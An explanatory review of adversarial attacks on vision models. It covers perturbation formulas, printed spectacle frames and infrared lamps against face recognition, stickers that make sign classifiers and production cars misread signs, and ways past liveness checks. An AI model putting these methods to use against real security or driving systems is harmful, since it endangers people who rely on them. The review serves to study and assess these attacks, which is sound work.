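# From adversarial examples in the laboratory to attacks on production systems

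## What an adversarial example is, and why a hosted model was hard to reach

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or a specific output the attacker chose beforehand. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original "dog" labels the altered copy "cat". Researchers call this change a perturbation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in neural networks. Spammers had been evading statistical filters for much longer, but in neural networks a calculation could find the errors reliably.

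Getting such an image into someone else's running system was a separate problem that researchers mostly did not address for several years. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, noted that all earlier work on neural networks had let the attacker supply data directly to the model. Attackers often can't do this with a hosted model, which runs inside a system they don't control. Its input comes from a camera, or from software that has already filtered and resized what the attacker sent.

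Usage of the term "adversarial example" varies. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, including one made from scratch. The usual mathematical formulation covers only inputs that an attacker made by changing an ordinary input.

### Computing the perturbation

Let $x$ be the ordinary input, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Let $r$ be the perturbation, $f$ the model and $y$ the output the attacker wants. Sun, Tan and Zhou (2018), in *A survey of practical adversarial example attacks*, write the attacker's task as

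$$\min_r \; J(f(x+r),\, y) + \text{penalty}(r)$$

The loss $J$ is a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches $y$. The penalty grows with the size of the perturbation. Without it, the attacker could turn the dog photograph into a photograph of a cat. She computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to lower the sum of the loss and the penalty. She moves the pixels a small step that way and repeats until the loss falls below a threshold. An attacker who wants any mistake runs an untargeted attack, which pushes the output as far as possible from the correct label.

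Researchers mostly measure the size of $r$ in one of three ways, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines precisely. $L_0$ is the number of pixels that changed. $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

A made-up classifier with four pixels shows the difference. Suppose it computes the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 4x_4$ and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The image (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.1) scores −0.2, so it is a dog. Either of these perturbations makes it a cat:

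| Perturbation | New score | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.05, −0.05, +0.05, −0.05) | +0.3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0, 0, −0.1) | +0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An $L_0$ penalty favours the single-pixel change and an $L_\infty$ penalty favours the one spread over all four pixels, while $L_2$ rates them equal. The spread-out change is also what the fast gradient sign method produces, a one-step recipe from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

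$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla J)$$

A real photograph has many thousands of pixels, so an attack can change each one much less. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

None of the three measures closely matches what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under all three.

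### Four kinds of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute the gradient exactly, so the attack needs few queries. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier that sorts tiny photographs into ten categories, changing no colour value by more than 8/255. A standard white-box method caused a misclassification in all 100 trials, after about seven queries on average.

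A black-box attacker does not have the model's parameters, but may know something about its design and may be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Some services return a confidence score for every label, while others return only the top label or nothing that an outsider can observe directly.

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can use a transfer attack. She computes the perturbation on a substitute model that she owns, where she has full white-box access, and then tries the result on the target. This can work because, as Szegedy and colleagues had found, classifiers with different architectures or different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. The transfer can also fail, and the attacker may not know whether it has worked until she tries it.

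Query attacks work directly on the target model. The attacker sends an altered input, reads the answer, keeps the alteration if it helped, and tries again. On the same small classifier, Eykholt and colleagues' query attack again succeeded every time, using about 63 queries on average. That is few enough to be practical, but the inputs closely resemble one another and arrive in quick succession, so an operator looking for this pattern could detect it.

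### The attacker in front of the camera

Sun and colleagues surveyed the field when attacks outside the laboratory were still rare, which they attributed to the lack of an interface for giving input directly to the model. An attacker in the laboratory can give the model the finished image $x + r$, while a practical attacker can only change the dog itself. The input path, meaning everything an input passes through before the model receives it, lies between the dog and the model.

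One of their examples is a door that opens by face recognition. Commercial products will differ in the order and details of the steps, but a simplified version works as follows.

1. At home, the attacker photographs her face and computes a perturbation that makes a model label the photograph as an employee. The result is a value for every pixel of that one photograph, and so far nothing has gone missing.
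2. She has to put the change on her face. Printers and make-up cannot produce every colour the calculation calls for, so part of the change disappears here.
3. She stands at the door, and the camera takes a new picture at another distance and angle and in other light. The pattern no longer falls on the pixels she computed it for.
4. The lens and sensor blend neighbouring points, which wipes out fine detail.
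5. Software compresses the picture, finds the face, crops it and resizes it. More detail goes.
6. A liveness check, a separate program that tests whether a living person is present, may reject a printed photograph or an odd object on the face. The attempt can end here before the recognition model runs.
7. The model compares what remains with the stored faces, and the door software acts on the answer.

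The four-pixel image illustrates how much damage step 4 alone can do. Suppose the lens averages the first pixel with the second and the third with the fourth. All four values come out at 0.35, with or without the spread-out perturbation, because the pluses and minuses cancel. The single-pixel change remains at half strength across two pixels and leaves the score at −0.55, so the image is still classified as a dog.

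Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, cropped the photos and gave them to Inception v3, whose parameters they knew. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the model labels correctly again after this process. With pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 255, the rate was 12.5% for the one-step method and 72.2% for a method that works in many small steps.

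On the computer, the finer method cut the model's accuracy to 1.0%, against 36.3% for the one-step method. When the images were printed and photographed, accuracy recovered to 60.0% under the finer method but stayed at 36.4% under the one-step method. The researchers suspect that the finer method depends on subtle combinations of pixel values that a camera does not preserve. Each figure rests on about a hundred images and one classifier, which they ran themselves. But they had done nothing to help their images survive the camera, so the 72.2% figure overstates how much of a barrier it was.

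Helping the image survive is what Sun and colleagues recommend to anyone designing a practical attack. The attacker first settles the mounting, meaning how she will put the perturbation on something she does control, such as a sticker. She then adds a penalty for each thing that could go wrong:

$$\min_r \; J(x+r,\, y) + \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(r)$$

Here $J$ measures how far the model's output is from the target. One penalty might apply to colours the printer cannot reproduce, and another to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The optimiser then looks for a perturbation that fools the model and can be physically produced. The survey covers three such attacks, which used printed spectacle frames, infrared light on the face, and altered road signs. Sun and colleagues call these attacks on real systems, which is a generous description because the road-sign researchers had trained the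 target classifiers themselves.

### Why system integrity is the dividing condition

All of this assumes that the attacker has not altered the software or data inside the target, a condition Sun and colleagues call integrity. Without it, an intruder can bypass the camera and write $x + r$ directly to where the model reads its input. But an intruder with that much control can often change the decision too, and she doesn't need a perturbation if she can change "no match" to "match" in the door's software.

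Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers let attackers assume almost any access they like, yet expect every defence to work inside the model, with no help from the surrounding system. Their detailed example is an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2023 against software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who wants to open a patient's file unnoticed and makes other requests to disguise that one. The attack assumes white-box access to the detector.

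Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get that access, since a hospital's IT staff presumably run the detector. They also doubt that she could know enough of the access log. When the attacker knew only part of it, the attack still hid the target request 70% of the time, but the success rate for the covering requests fell from 100% to 25%. Even then, the attacker had to know some 24,700 requests from a single week, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 in that time. They conclude that a realistic version of the attack would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the detector entirely.

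The estimate of 140 is somewhat unfair, since Xu and colleagues also let the attacker observe requests made by colleagues, but that hardly closes so large a gap. The larger weakness is that the estimate concerns only one paper, which Eykholt and colleagues call representative. They support their wider complaint by counting 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion at two major security conferences in 2023. That count shows that the field published more on attacks than on defences, but not that the other 20 attack papers make the same assumption.

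Their cases from outside the literature also mark the limits of the integrity argument. They took four from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, which began in 2018, two fraudsters in China defeated the face recognition that guarded a tax system. They made lifelike moving images from high-definition photographs and fed them to the recognition and liveness checks through a modified phone that bypassed its own camera. They controlled the sensor feed completely, but they had no access to the model inside the app. Deceiving the model was therefore still necessary. (They used fake faces, not computed perturbations, but a perturbation could have travelled the same way.)

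The argument is also weak when a system is designed to accept input from strangers. Researchers found that Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. They sent many emails, used the scores to train a substitute model, and used that model to design messages that evaded the real one, all without altering anything inside Proofpoint's systems. At Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, a misconfigured server exposed source code and credentials to the public. An outsider could have used them to download model information, and read access to a model is enough for a white-box attack even if the attacker cannot directly change the model's decisions.

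Partial physical access is an intermediate case. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attacker can reach the camera's lens but not its software. A sticker on the lens can add only blurry dots to the image, not the fine patterns of a typical digital attack. A manufactured sticker still produced the intended wrong label 52% of the time on real video, averaged over five pairs of true and target labels. The integrity argument is therefore strong where the same permissions cover both the model's input and its decision, as they might inside a single door controller, and weak where an outsider can reach the input but not the decision.

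For systems that do answer outsiders, Eykholt and colleagues suggest watching for signs that an attack is being prepared. They tested a detector that remembers the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when a new one closely resembles an old one. The model behind it had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The white-box attacker caused a misclassification before detection in 7 of 100 trials, and the query attacker did so in 13. When the attackers put 35 rounds of harmless images between their real attempts, the figures rose to 25 and 23. With longer gaps they almost always succeeded, but they needed many more queries. This kind of detector also works only if the attacker's queries reach it. An attacker who works on a leaked copy sends none, and the researchers concede that an attacker can train a substitute by sending only harmless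 queries.

### Fooling a model and defeating a system

Making a model output the wrong label may not be enough to defeat the system that uses it. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an intruder who must pass as a particular employee at a guarded entrance. Printed glasses might fool the recognition software, but the guard also sees the intruder's face and may compare it with the picture the software returned. They think an intruder with the choice would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool both the software and the guard.

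A system can also fail when its model works correctly. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could design a subtle adversarial sticker for it. She could also knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because wind blows them down, and a classifier that resists small perturbations doesn't help when the sign is gone.

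Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Most of them worked at Microsoft Research, and they had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process data outside the range they could handle.

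The surrounding system also made attacks harder. Evtimov and colleagues report that even attackers who knew every component and parameter seldom succeeded at the first attempt, and that physical adversarial objects filmed on video worked in some frames and failed in others. They give no success rates, so this is more an informed account than a measurement. But it suggests that a fixed limit on failed attempts would hinder an attacker more than tests on an isolated model imply.

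Gilmer and colleagues also question whether small perturbations are worthwhile for an attacker with direct access to the pixels. Some cloud services give customers this access, which lets an attacker replace the whole image. A perturbation is useful when the attacker needs to preserve the original content. Their example is a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter. The picture may look odd, but the audience must still be able to follow the fight.

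### Changing the numbers and changing the object

Changes to malware face a stricter constraint, because the altered program must still run and do its harm. A malware classifier typically works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that other software extracts from the program. One number might record whether an Android app requests permission to send text messages. Changing that number from 1 to 0 could make the classifier label the app harmless, but an app that sends fraudulent text messages needs the permission to work.

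*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a problem of working backwards. Software turns an object $z$ into features $\varphi(z)$. The attacker can compute the features she wants, but generally no formula turns them back into a working program. She has to search among changes to the program itself, and any change may alter other features she meant to leave alone.

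Pierazzi and colleagues require the designer of such an attack to state which changes the attacker can make, which functions must survive them, how the result will look to a human analyst, and which ordinary preprocessing it must withstand. An earlier attack on Android classifiers was vulnerable to such preprocessing. It only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions, so the malware kept working, but a routine check for unused permissions could have removed the additions.

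Their own attack transplants working code from one program into another. On a collection of 170,000 Android apps, it evaded both DREBIN, a leading research classifier, and a version of DREBIN hardened against attack. It took a few minutes per app on average. They ran both classifiers themselves, so the altered apps didn't have to pass an app store's upload checks first.

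## Face recognition: printed spectacle frames and infrared light

Someone attacking face recognition usually has one of two aims. In impersonation, she wants the software to identify her as a particular other person, perhaps to unlock that person's laptop. In dodging, she only wants it to fail to identify her correctly, perhaps because the police are searching surveillance video for her.

In both cases the attacker controls her own appearance but not the camera or the recognition software. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, measured how much this limits her. Working on stored photographs, they could change any pixel of a face and succeeded at every attempt, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, which would drown out a change that small.

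### Computing colours for a spectacle frame

The researchers instead put much stronger colours on a pair of glasses and left the skin unchanged. The front of a thick-rimmed frame covers about 6.5% of the face image. Glasses are also common, though the researchers didn't test whether bystanders would notice these.

The optimiser starts from a frame in one solid colour and adjusts it step by step to minimise

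$$\sum_{x \in X} J(f(x+r),\, t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r)$$

Here $X$ is a set of about 30 photographs of the attacker, $t$ is the target person, and $J$ shrinks as the model's confidence in $t$ rises. For dodging, $J$ shrinks as the model's confidence in the attacker's real identity falls. Because the sum runs over many photographs, a single pattern has to work across small changes in pose. At each step the program also shifts the frame by up to three pixels and turns it by up to four degrees, since glasses move on the nose. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weights of two penalties.

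$NPS$ is the non-printability score, which deals with the printer. For a pixel of colour $\hat p$ it is

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

where $P$ is a set of colours the printer can produce. The score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours. Suppose instead that a printer has only three shades of grey: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0 × 0.3 = 0, because it matches a shade exactly. A pixel of 0.6 scores 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008, and a white pixel of 1.0 scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, ten times as much.

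$TV$ is the total variation. It deals with the camera, which captures sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels badly:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

For each pixel, the formula combines the difference from the pixel below with the difference from the pixel to the right, ignoring any neighbour outside the patch. The two patches here each have four pixels and the same average brightness.

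| Top row / bottom row | Calculation | $TV$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.6 | √(0.1² + 0.1²) + 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.2, 0.8 / 0.8, 0.2 | √(0.6² + 0.6²) + 0.6 + 0.6 | 2.05 |

The checkerboard incurs six times the penalty of the gentle slope, so the optimiser will produce it only if it is much better at making the model misclassify the face.

A printer also gets many colours slightly wrong. The researchers measured these errors and, for each pixel, chose the colour that would print closest to the one they wanted. They printed the frames on glossy photo paper for about 22 cents a pair and stuck them to real glasses. The computation took up to four and a half hours on a laptop.

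### Three people wearing the frames

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly while it took 30 to 50 pictures for each attack. The attacks were white-box, against two models that the researchers had built by adding new final layers to a published face network. One model could recognise ten people and the other 143, and both groups included the three wearers.

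Dodging succeeded if the model's top answer was anyone but the wearer. Against the larger model, all three wearers succeeded in every picture. Against the smaller one, they succeeded in 100%, 97% and 80% of pictures. The wearer with the 80% rate needed a bigger pair of frames, covering 10% of the image, to reach it, because he had failed in every picture with the normal pair. The researchers suspect the model had come to associate glasses with him because he was the only person who wore them in the training pictures.

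Impersonation results were less consistent. Each wearer tried to impersonate one target per model. The researchers measured how often the target was the model's top answer, and how often it was the top answer with enough confidence to pass a threshold. An operator would normally set such a threshold to keep strangers out.

| Model | Wearer and target | Top answer | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
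| 10 people | A as Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B as wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C as Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A as John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B as Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C as Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column of Sharif and colleagues' table shows that neither of the two attacks with a 16% success rate worked in any picture once a threshold was applied. This weakens their remark that one success in six might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. Still, four of the six impersonations worked when the frames were printed, photographed and tested against the threshold, and Kurakin and colleagues had published their printed photographs only that same year.

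The study also attacked Face++, a commercial cloud service. The researchers trained it on their ten people and then attacked it through queries, to which it returned only the three most likely names, each with a confidence score. If the target was not among the three, the program first aimed for an intermediate person and continued from there. All four impersonations succeeded after 25 to 134 queries on average, well within the 50,000 free queries the service allowed each month. However, the researchers submitted image files with the frames drawn on, and nobody wore those frames in front of a camera.

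### Infrared lamps under the peak of a cap

Printed frames are conspicuous, and each target needs a new pair. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used infrared light instead. Many camera sensors detect near-infrared light, which the eye cannot see, and record it as pale purple. Small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap can therefore cast spots on the wearer's face that only the camera records.

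A lamp can only make a roughly round spot, so an optimiser that is free to choose every pixel would produce patterns no lamp could match. Zhou and colleagues had it choose the settings of the spots. Four numbers describe each one: horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness. The spot is brightest in the middle and fades outwards along a bell curve, with a fixed mix of red, green and blue that the researchers had measured on a real face. The task becomes

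$$\min_{a,\,\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_5} \; J\Big(f\big(x + a\sum_i m(\theta_i)\big),\; f(v)\Big)$$

where $x$ is a photograph of the attacker, $v$ one of the victim, $\theta_i$ the four numbers for spot $i$, $m$ the function that draws the spot, and $a$ the overall strength. That makes 21 numbers in all. Every pattern they can describe is already smooth and of the right colour, so the attack needs neither of the two penalties.

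The target model was FaceNet, which Google published in 2015. It turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the software treats two photographs as showing the same person if the distance between their lists is below a threshold, here 1.242. The researchers ran a public copy of the model themselves, so this attack was also white-box.

The attacker sits in front of a computer and adjusts the lamps to match the calculated pattern. The computer photographs him with the lamps off and then on, and subtracts one picture from the other to isolate the spots. It shows him which way to move each lamp and whether its spot is too bright or too large. It also displays the distance that the face recognition system computes between his face and the victim's, so he can then ignore the calculated pattern and move the lamps in whatever direction lowers that number. This last step sometimes gave a better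 result than the calculated pattern, because real spots on a curved face are not quite the circles used in the calculation.

One experimenter tried four victims, using three lamps and ten minutes of tuning for each, and got below the threshold every time. The victims were drawn at random from photographs already fairly close to his own, at a distance between 1.242 and 1.4. Success depended heavily on this distance in a larger study, in which the researchers computed patterns for three attackers against a public collection of faces. The optimiser found a pattern that would work for 73–76% of victims in that nearest range, 47–48% between 1.4 and 1.55, and only 14–19% between 1.55 and 1.7. Nobody wore these patterns, so the "over 70%" in the paper's abstract is a calculated rate for victims who already resembled the attacker.

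The paper reports a 100% success rate for dodging, based on a five-second video of one person turning his head. The lamps put so much light on his face that the software detected no face in any frame, which required no computed perturbation. Zhou and colleagues estimated the light at about one and a half times the intensity of sunlight. Because the light was so strong, they decided against recruiting many volunteers and gave the experimenter five minutes' rest after each minute of exposure.

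### Did these studies reach real systems?

Sun and colleagues' claim that such studies had bridged the gap to real systems is too strong for faces, as it is for road signs. (Zhe Zhou, who led the infrared study, also co-wrote their survey.) The printed glasses were tested only on models that the researchers had built, and the infrared lamps only on a copy of FaceNet running on the researchers' own computer. Face++ was a commercial system, but it was tested with image files rather than with a person in front of a camera.

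Zhou and colleagues defend their white-box assumption by arguing that app developers rarely train their own models and mostly embed well-known ones. That is plausible for small developers, but the study didn't attack any product built this way. The two studies showed that, under favourable conditions, a perturbation can still work when it is physically mounted and captured by a camera. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that attackers in the street would face a wider range of lighting and distances.

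Neither evaluation included a liveness check. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, distinguish two kinds. In an active check, the user has to do something, such as blink or turn her head. A passive check searches a picture or video the system has already taken for signs of a print, a screen or a mask.

Sun and colleagues favoured such checks, placed between the camera and the model, because defences inside the model had mostly failed once attackers adapted to them. They hoped that methods less dependent on machine learning would do better, and that liveness detection might detect printed frames. This may not work, because a person wearing printed frames is alive and can blink on request, and Sun and colleagues themselves expect attackers to start from an object that passes the check. Developers can also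 train passive checks on real and fake faces, so these checks may share the weaknesses of other learned models.

A check specifically for the infrared attack looks more promising. Zhou and colleagues built a tool to adjust their lamps that already finds infrared spots in a picture, and they suggest screening images for such spots before recognition. They rejected an infrared filter on the lens because surveillance cameras need infrared at night. They thought a filter too expensive for ordinary phones and laptops, and every phone and laptop camera they tried was sensitive to infrared.

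Stricter checks also reject more real users. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three phones. In office light, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of real people on every phone. In very dim light, only one of the nine did. One system rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of people in dim light on one of the phones. An operator whose customers open accounts in poorly lit rooms at home can't make such a check much stricter.

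### Commercial systems in 2025 and 2026

An attacker can impersonate someone more simply with a mask or video of the victim than with a computed perturbation, and there is better evidence that these simpler methods work on commercial products. The mask or video already shows the features that the recognition model uses, so the attacker only has to get past the liveness check.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 commercial liveness systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, and most accepted more attacks than its limit allowed. According to SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud*, the threats included deepfakes, masks and digital displays. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (2026) reports that only one of the twelve passive systems met the limit, and only two others came close. The one that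 met it, from the vendor Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. Three of the six active systems also met the limit, including one that accepted no attacks but narrowly missed the separate 5% limit for rejecting real users.

There is one small test of optimised perturbations on a commercial camera. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the pattern on a phone screen that the attacker holds near her mouth. They used a transfer attack, optimising the pattern against three public models and then trying it on a camera whose maker they do not name. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each method. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 56% of attempts with the total-variation penalty and 48% without it. Three older methods, displayed on the same phone screen, caused failures in 24–28% of attempts.

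The researchers had expected a screen to make the smoothness penalty unnecessary, but these figures give that idea little support. The researchers also report that a blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, which suggests that the pattern matters and not just the covered mouth, but they give no rates for this comparison. A larger limitation is that they tested only dodging. The result is relevant to surveillance but not to breaking in, because a door controlled by face recognition stays closed to anyone the camera fails to recognise. They did not test proprietary defences either.

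Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) report in *Ghost Attack* that a theatre trick can defeat recognition and liveness checks together, again without a computed perturbation. An angled sheet of glass reflects a tablet showing the victim's face, so the camera sees that face laid over the attacker's. They tested only open-source recognition models, and used photographs on a laptop screen in place of live attackers. Even without the reflection, the liveness checks accepted more than 93% of these photographs as real people. This suggests that the checks were poor, since they should reject a photograph on a screen, although Fitzsimmons and Czajka take it as evidence that living subjects would give the same results.

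The fraudsters in the Chinese tax case used an injected camera feed, which bypasses the lens. Tests with masks and screens held up to a camera are therefore a poor guide to how well a product would resist this attack.

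## Traffic signs: from test stickers to cars on sale

Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, so an attacker needs no access to the car. But the attack is difficult because the car's camera is moving. The sign looks small at first, grows as the car approaches, and leaves the frame at a steep angle. The lighting also varies.

Kurakin and colleagues avoided most of this by photographing their printed images indoors, with the phone pointing roughly straight at the page. When they applied single distortions on a computer, changes in brightness and contrast did little harm to the adversarial images, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80–90% of those made in many small steps. Selecting images that fooled the classifier with high confidence before printing did not always help. With this selection, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the one-step method but rose to 87.5% for the method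 with the finest perturbations. An attacker who wants a perturbation to work on the road has to account for the distortions when computing it.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a way to do this called expectation over transformation. The program looks for an altered object $x'$ that fools the model on average over many simulated views:

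$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

$T$ is a range of random transformations, such as rotations and changes in distance or light, and $t(x')$ is the picture the model would receive after one of them. $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label $y$. The second term limits the visible change. In it, $d$ measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. At each step, the program draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and moves the pixels in the average direction.

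The logarithm makes a complete failure in any one view expensive. Here are two made-up patterns, with the probability of the attacker's label at three distances:

| Pattern | 5 m | 15 m | 30 m | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −1.84 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

Pattern A is almost perfect close up, but the program prefers B.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle, which they photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3, whose parameters they knew, labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59. Fooling a model from a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, which is easier to see. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that very small changes can also work after printing if the program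 computes its loss from the model's outputs on photographs of the printouts, but the experiment used only six images.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to real road signs. (Eykholt later led the 2024 critique of attacks that assume unrealistic access.) Their program minimises

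$$\lambda \|M r\|_p + NPS(M r) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M r)),\, y\big)$$

$M$ is a mask that confines the perturbation $r$ to the sign, or to a few patches on it that could pass for graffiti. The $x_i$ are pictures of the sign, and $T_i$ rotates and scales the stickers to fit picture $i$. $NPS$ is the printability penalty from the spectacle-frame study. Athalye and colleagues simulated every view, but this program also uses real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulation may miss physical effects.

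To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then placed the mask over those places and ran the program again.

The researchers wanted a classifier to label a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". Stickers in abstract blocks achieved this from all 15 test positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet, though sometimes narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the speed limit scored 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. Stickers that spelled out graffiti worked from 10 positions, and four of the five failures were at 5 feet. The researchers also drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car, and later classified every tenth frame of the video. With the abstract stickers, 84.8% of these frames were classified as the speed limit.

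Eykholt and colleagues classified the sign with a small network they had built themselves, not with the car's own software. The network, LISA-CNN, distinguishes 17 types of American sign, and they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they used random crops that still showed most of the sign, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, recognised the altered stop signs without trouble. The paper attributes this to cropping. A classifier labels a picture that somebody has already cropped, but a car needs a detector, which finds the objects in a whole scene and draws its own box around each one. The box shifts from frame to frame, so the pattern never sits in quite the same place.

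This objection did not last long. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their program to YOLO v2, which divides the picture into a 19 × 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep its probability below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes, so the program minimises the highest one:

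$$J = \max_{s,\,b} \; P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

where $s$ is the grid cell and $b$ the box. The program also had to simulate more changes of size and position. The stickers hid the sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A full-sign poster computed for YOLO also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, in 40.2% of outdoor frames. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) measures success in the same way, as a share of frames, both for hiding a sign and for making the detector see one that isn't there.

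Detectors are a more realistic target than classifiers that are given hand-cropped pictures, but the detectors attacked were also public models that the researchers ran themselves. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that most published attacks still targeted classifiers, and that LISA-CNN had become a standard target. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), which tests plain black or white stickers on Street View images of signs, still uses LISA-CNN.

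### A production car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) from Harman's automotive security unit tested the sign reader built into a car they did not name. They had no access to its model and could see only its final output, so they used a transfer attack. They trained their own classifiers on German speed signs and used expectation over transformation to compute signs that would be read as a different speed limit. They restricted the changes to shades of grey so that they might pass for wear or sun damage.

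The researchers displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, because printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that transferred would have been slow and expensive. They photographed the screen from several distances and angles and gave the photographs to a second classifier that had not been used in the calculation. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers chose which of these to print by eye and by score.

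The researchers placed the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h over several laps. Around 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of attacks to transfer. However, the 40% applies only to signs that had already passed the television test and been selected by hand. This is a fair way to run the attack, since an attacker could do the same filtering at home, but the figure cannot be compared with transfer rates for unfiltered examples.

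Some signs made the car's sign reader freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. When the car did not react to a sign at all, they counted a failure, because they considered ignoring an adversarial sign a valid response. But an attacker who wants the car to miss a stop sign would count no reaction as a success.

### Four car models from top-selling brands

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported the largest test on cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and called them C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they revealed only that the four were among a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson.

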